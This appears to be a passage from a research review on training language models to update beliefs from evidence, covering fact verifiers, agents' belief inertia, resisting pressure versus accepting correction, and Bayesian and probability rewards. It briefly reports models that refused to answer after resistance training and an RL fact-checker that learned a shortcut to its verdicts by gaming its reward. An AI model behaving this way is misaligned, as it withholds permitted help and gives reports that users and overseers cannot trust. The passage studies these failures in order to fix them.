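| Version | FEVER: accuracy | FEVER: kept | Climate-FEVER: accuracy | Climate-FEVER: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.1% | 56% | 69.4% | 63% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 84.5% | 96% |
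| REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 74.9% | 4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate but also much more likely to keep its verdict without the evidence. One likely reason is that Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's "not enough information" claims, so this version had no training examples where withholding a verdict was right. Including those claims would have made the comparison fairer.

REAL was almost 10 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims, but the two were within about a point of each other on the other three data sets. Every test claim had a definite verdict, so a verifier that had become too cautious would lose accuracy in this way.

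Withdrawing an unsupported verdict is also different from reversing a wrong one. REAL doesn't single out claims that the model had judged wrongly from memory, so these results don't show how often it corrects those errors.

### Agents that overlook what they see

An embodied agent acts step by step in a physical or simulated environment and must revise its beliefs about that environment as it goes. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied language models doing household tasks and science experiments in text-only simulations. In one example, the agent observes a knife on the table, then writes that it still needs to find a knife and goes to search for one. The researchers call this failure to update "belief inertia".

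They measured an agent's belief by adding a yes/no question to its record of the task, such as whether a key is in a box, and comparing the raw scores the model gave to "yes" and "no". To remove any general preference for one word, they subtracted the same difference without the record:

belief value = y × [(yes − no, with the record) − (yes − no, without it)]

Here y is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so a negative value means the belief is wrong. Suppose "yes" scores 2 points below "no" with the record and 1 point above "no" without it. If the true answer is yes, the value is −2 − 1 = −3.

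Wang and colleagues applied the probe to 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored an observation. The probe's average value was near zero before the relevant action and strongly negative after it, before the agent saw the result. The observation raised the value only slightly, so the belief stayed wrong. Shortening the record to the last two turns did not fix the problem in 95% of the cases, so a long, crowded record is an unlikely cause.

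The belief value is negative after the observation partly because the researchers chose cases where the agent's next thought ignored the observation. A separate check found that the probe's output usually matches that thought. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers added a correct description of the environment. The belief value turned positive and agents completed more tasks, so they could use the information once it was stated explicitly, although the description may also have contained details missing from the observation.

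One remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the agent write down what it expected to see, compare that with what it saw, and revise a short summary of the environment, which replaces most of the record. Prompting DeepSeek V3.2 with this method raised success rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and building it into the training of two small Qwen models raised them by 10.4. On unfamiliar science tasks, the success rate of Qwen2.5-3B trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, rose from 52.8% to 70.8%.

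Some of that 18-point gain may come from the shorter record. A rival method that summarises the record without comparing expectations and observations reached 64.9% on the same tasks, so the comparison may account for about 6 points. Extra writing doesn't seem to explain the benefit. On unfamiliar household tasks, DeepSeek succeeded 49.8% of the time with the method and 46.3% when it reflected repeatedly, even though repeated reflection produced more text.

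The agent writes its "expectation" when the observation is already in its input, so it isn't a true prediction. An agent could adjust the expectation to fit what it has just read and fail to notice that the observation was surprising. Asking for the prediction before the action would prevent this, but would require another model call.

### Teaching both acceptance and resistance

Ma and colleagues found that training a model only to resist pressure can make it harder to correct. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had already tried to train models both to resist pressure and to accept correction. Two models debated trivia questions, and the researchers generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it was right and how many right answers followed from it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring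 replies. They balanced examples of keeping a right answer with examples of giving up a wrong one.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on new trivia debates. In half of them, the model started with the right answer and saw an argument for a wrong one. In the other half, it started with a wrong answer and saw an argument for the right one.

| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Overall |
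|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Acceptance only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resistance only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Resistance training didn't make the 70B model better at keeping its right answers, partly because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions. It helped two smaller models keep their right answers, but those models also corrected far fewer of their wrong answers.

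Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined the 8B version of a balanced model to find out when it changes its answer. They could predict 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference.

This protects against bluffing, but it also meant the model mostly chose the answer it already rated more plausible. That works when the model has learned the right answer but failed to give it. It would help less with a confident mistake, where the model rates the correct answer as implausible and only evidence could show otherwise.

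Ma and colleagues later combined training against pressure with training to accept evidence. On EX-FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify, the share of right verdicts that Llama 3.1 8B gave up under pressure fell by 26 percentage points. It corrected its verdicts from a reference note about as often as before, instead of much less often. But the combined training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 pairings of four models with four datasets. Three of the seven involved Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure well.

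They also found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same neurons and attention heads, which may be why training one often disturbs the other.

### Learning how far to move

The methods so far reward right answers, but the evidence sometimes supports a wrong one. A model can therefore be rewarded for a lucky guess or penalized for a sensible one. Bayesian training instead trains the model on the answer an ideal reasoner would give.

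*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using models from earlier work by Qiu and colleagues. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer preferred. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained to copy the recommendations of a Bayesian program, and another was trained to name the customer's actual choice. The model has no information about the customer in the first round, so training on the actual choice teaches the second version to guess.

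The version trained on the program agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on actual choices and 33% expected by chance. This comparison favours the first version, because it was trained to agree with the program. Tsvilodub and colleagues also extracted each model's estimate of the customer's preferences from its activations. For the version trained on actual choices, these estimates contained more information than its recommendations used.

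Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated belief from decision more directly. They used reinforcement learning on problems with a known correct probability p*, and rewarded a model's stated probability p by

reward = 1 − (p − p*)².

In the caption example from the beginning, the detector's confidence should fall from 80% to 31%. A detector that stays at 80% would get a reward of 1 − 0.49² ≈ 0.76, and one that moves to 31% would get the full reward of 1. The reward doesn't depend on whether the caption is right.

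Rewarding accurate probabilities made the stated probabilities more accurate but didn't reliably improve decisions. A verifier trained this way could therefore learn to report the right drop in confidence and still keep its verdict. Rewarding good decisions didn't make the stated probabilities more accurate. Training on both goals improved both probabilities and decisions, but only when the test questions had the same format as the training questions.

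Training can also reward the change itself. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the highest reward when a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one and the lowest when it does the opposite. Unsuccessful revisions and needless revisions of right answers fall in between, and leaving the answer unchanged receives zero. This discourages needless changes, but a lucky change receives the same reward as a justified one because the reward depends on the result.

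### When the evidence is always right

If contrary evidence is correct in every training example, a model can get a perfect score by always following it, without learning to assess it. Ma and colleagues' training data has this weakness. Another language model wrote the reference notes from each question and its correct answer, while the messages applying pressure contained no evidence. A model could therefore learn to change its answer whenever it sees a reference note and keep it otherwise.

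The table shows what evidence each method trains on.

| Study | Accurate or incomplete evidence | Irrelevant or misleading material |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | The correct image | A false statement in the model's reasoning |
| Schuster and colleagues | Wikipedia sentences | Fictional sentences, which the verifier must treat as true |
| Deng and colleagues | Sentences that settle the claim | The other sentences, left after deletion |
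| Wang and colleagues | Observations from a simulator | No deliberately false observations |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Arguments for right answers | Arguments for wrong answers, in balance |
| Ma and colleagues | Notes supporting the right answer | Pressure without evidence |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | A customer's real choices | None in training; random choices in some tests |
| Sun, Wang and colleagues | Data with known probabilities | No false documents |

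None of these studies tested its method on live search results. Wang and colleagues warn that sparse, noisy or ambiguous observations could make their agent's beliefs unstable.

Adding misleading evidence to the training data also teaches the model how common such evidence is, which can cause errors if the proportion is different in use. Suppose half of the objections in training are right, and documents without a named source are twice as common among the wrong objections as among the right ones. The model should learn that an objection from such a document has 1 to 2 odds of being right, or a 33% chance. If nine in ten objections are right once the verifier is in use, the odds for the same document become 9 × ½ = 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance, but a verifier that still relied on the 33% estimate would reject the objection.

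A training set needs evidence that the model can recognise as misleading from its content, in roughly the proportion it will encounter after training. Otherwise, the model may learn to rely on a cue that works only in training. *Veri-R1* (2025) describes a fact-checker trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finding the right evidence. When the researchers removed another part of the reward, the validity weight, a Qwen model began to cover much less of the required evidence after sixty training steps. They concluded that it had learned a shortcut to its verdicts.

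Even the finished Veri-R1 relied heavily on trust labels. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped the "high" and "low" trust labels on sources without changing the sources' names or text. The swap changed 16% to 50% of Veri-R1's confident verdicts, compared with 4% to 23% for Qwen3 models. The paper proposes training a verifier on both versions of the labels with the same correct verdict, so that labels can affect how confident it is and whether it searches further, but not its verdict.

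That rule makes sense if an attacker can forge the labels. It is too strict when the labels are reliable, because if two documents contradict each other, the verdict should sometimes depend on which source is usually right.

Training with real searches exposes a verifier to a more natural mixture of evidence. *OpenFC* (2026) trains a fact-checker to search the web, open pages and decide when to stop, and evaluates it with a limit of 30 tool calls. The evaluation blocks professional fact-checking sites and pages that are undated or too recent, so the verifier can't copy a published verdict. The verifier can answer "conflicting evidence" when credible sources disagree and nothing settles the disagreement. To measure whether such a verifier corrects itself, researchers would have to record its verdict before the first search.
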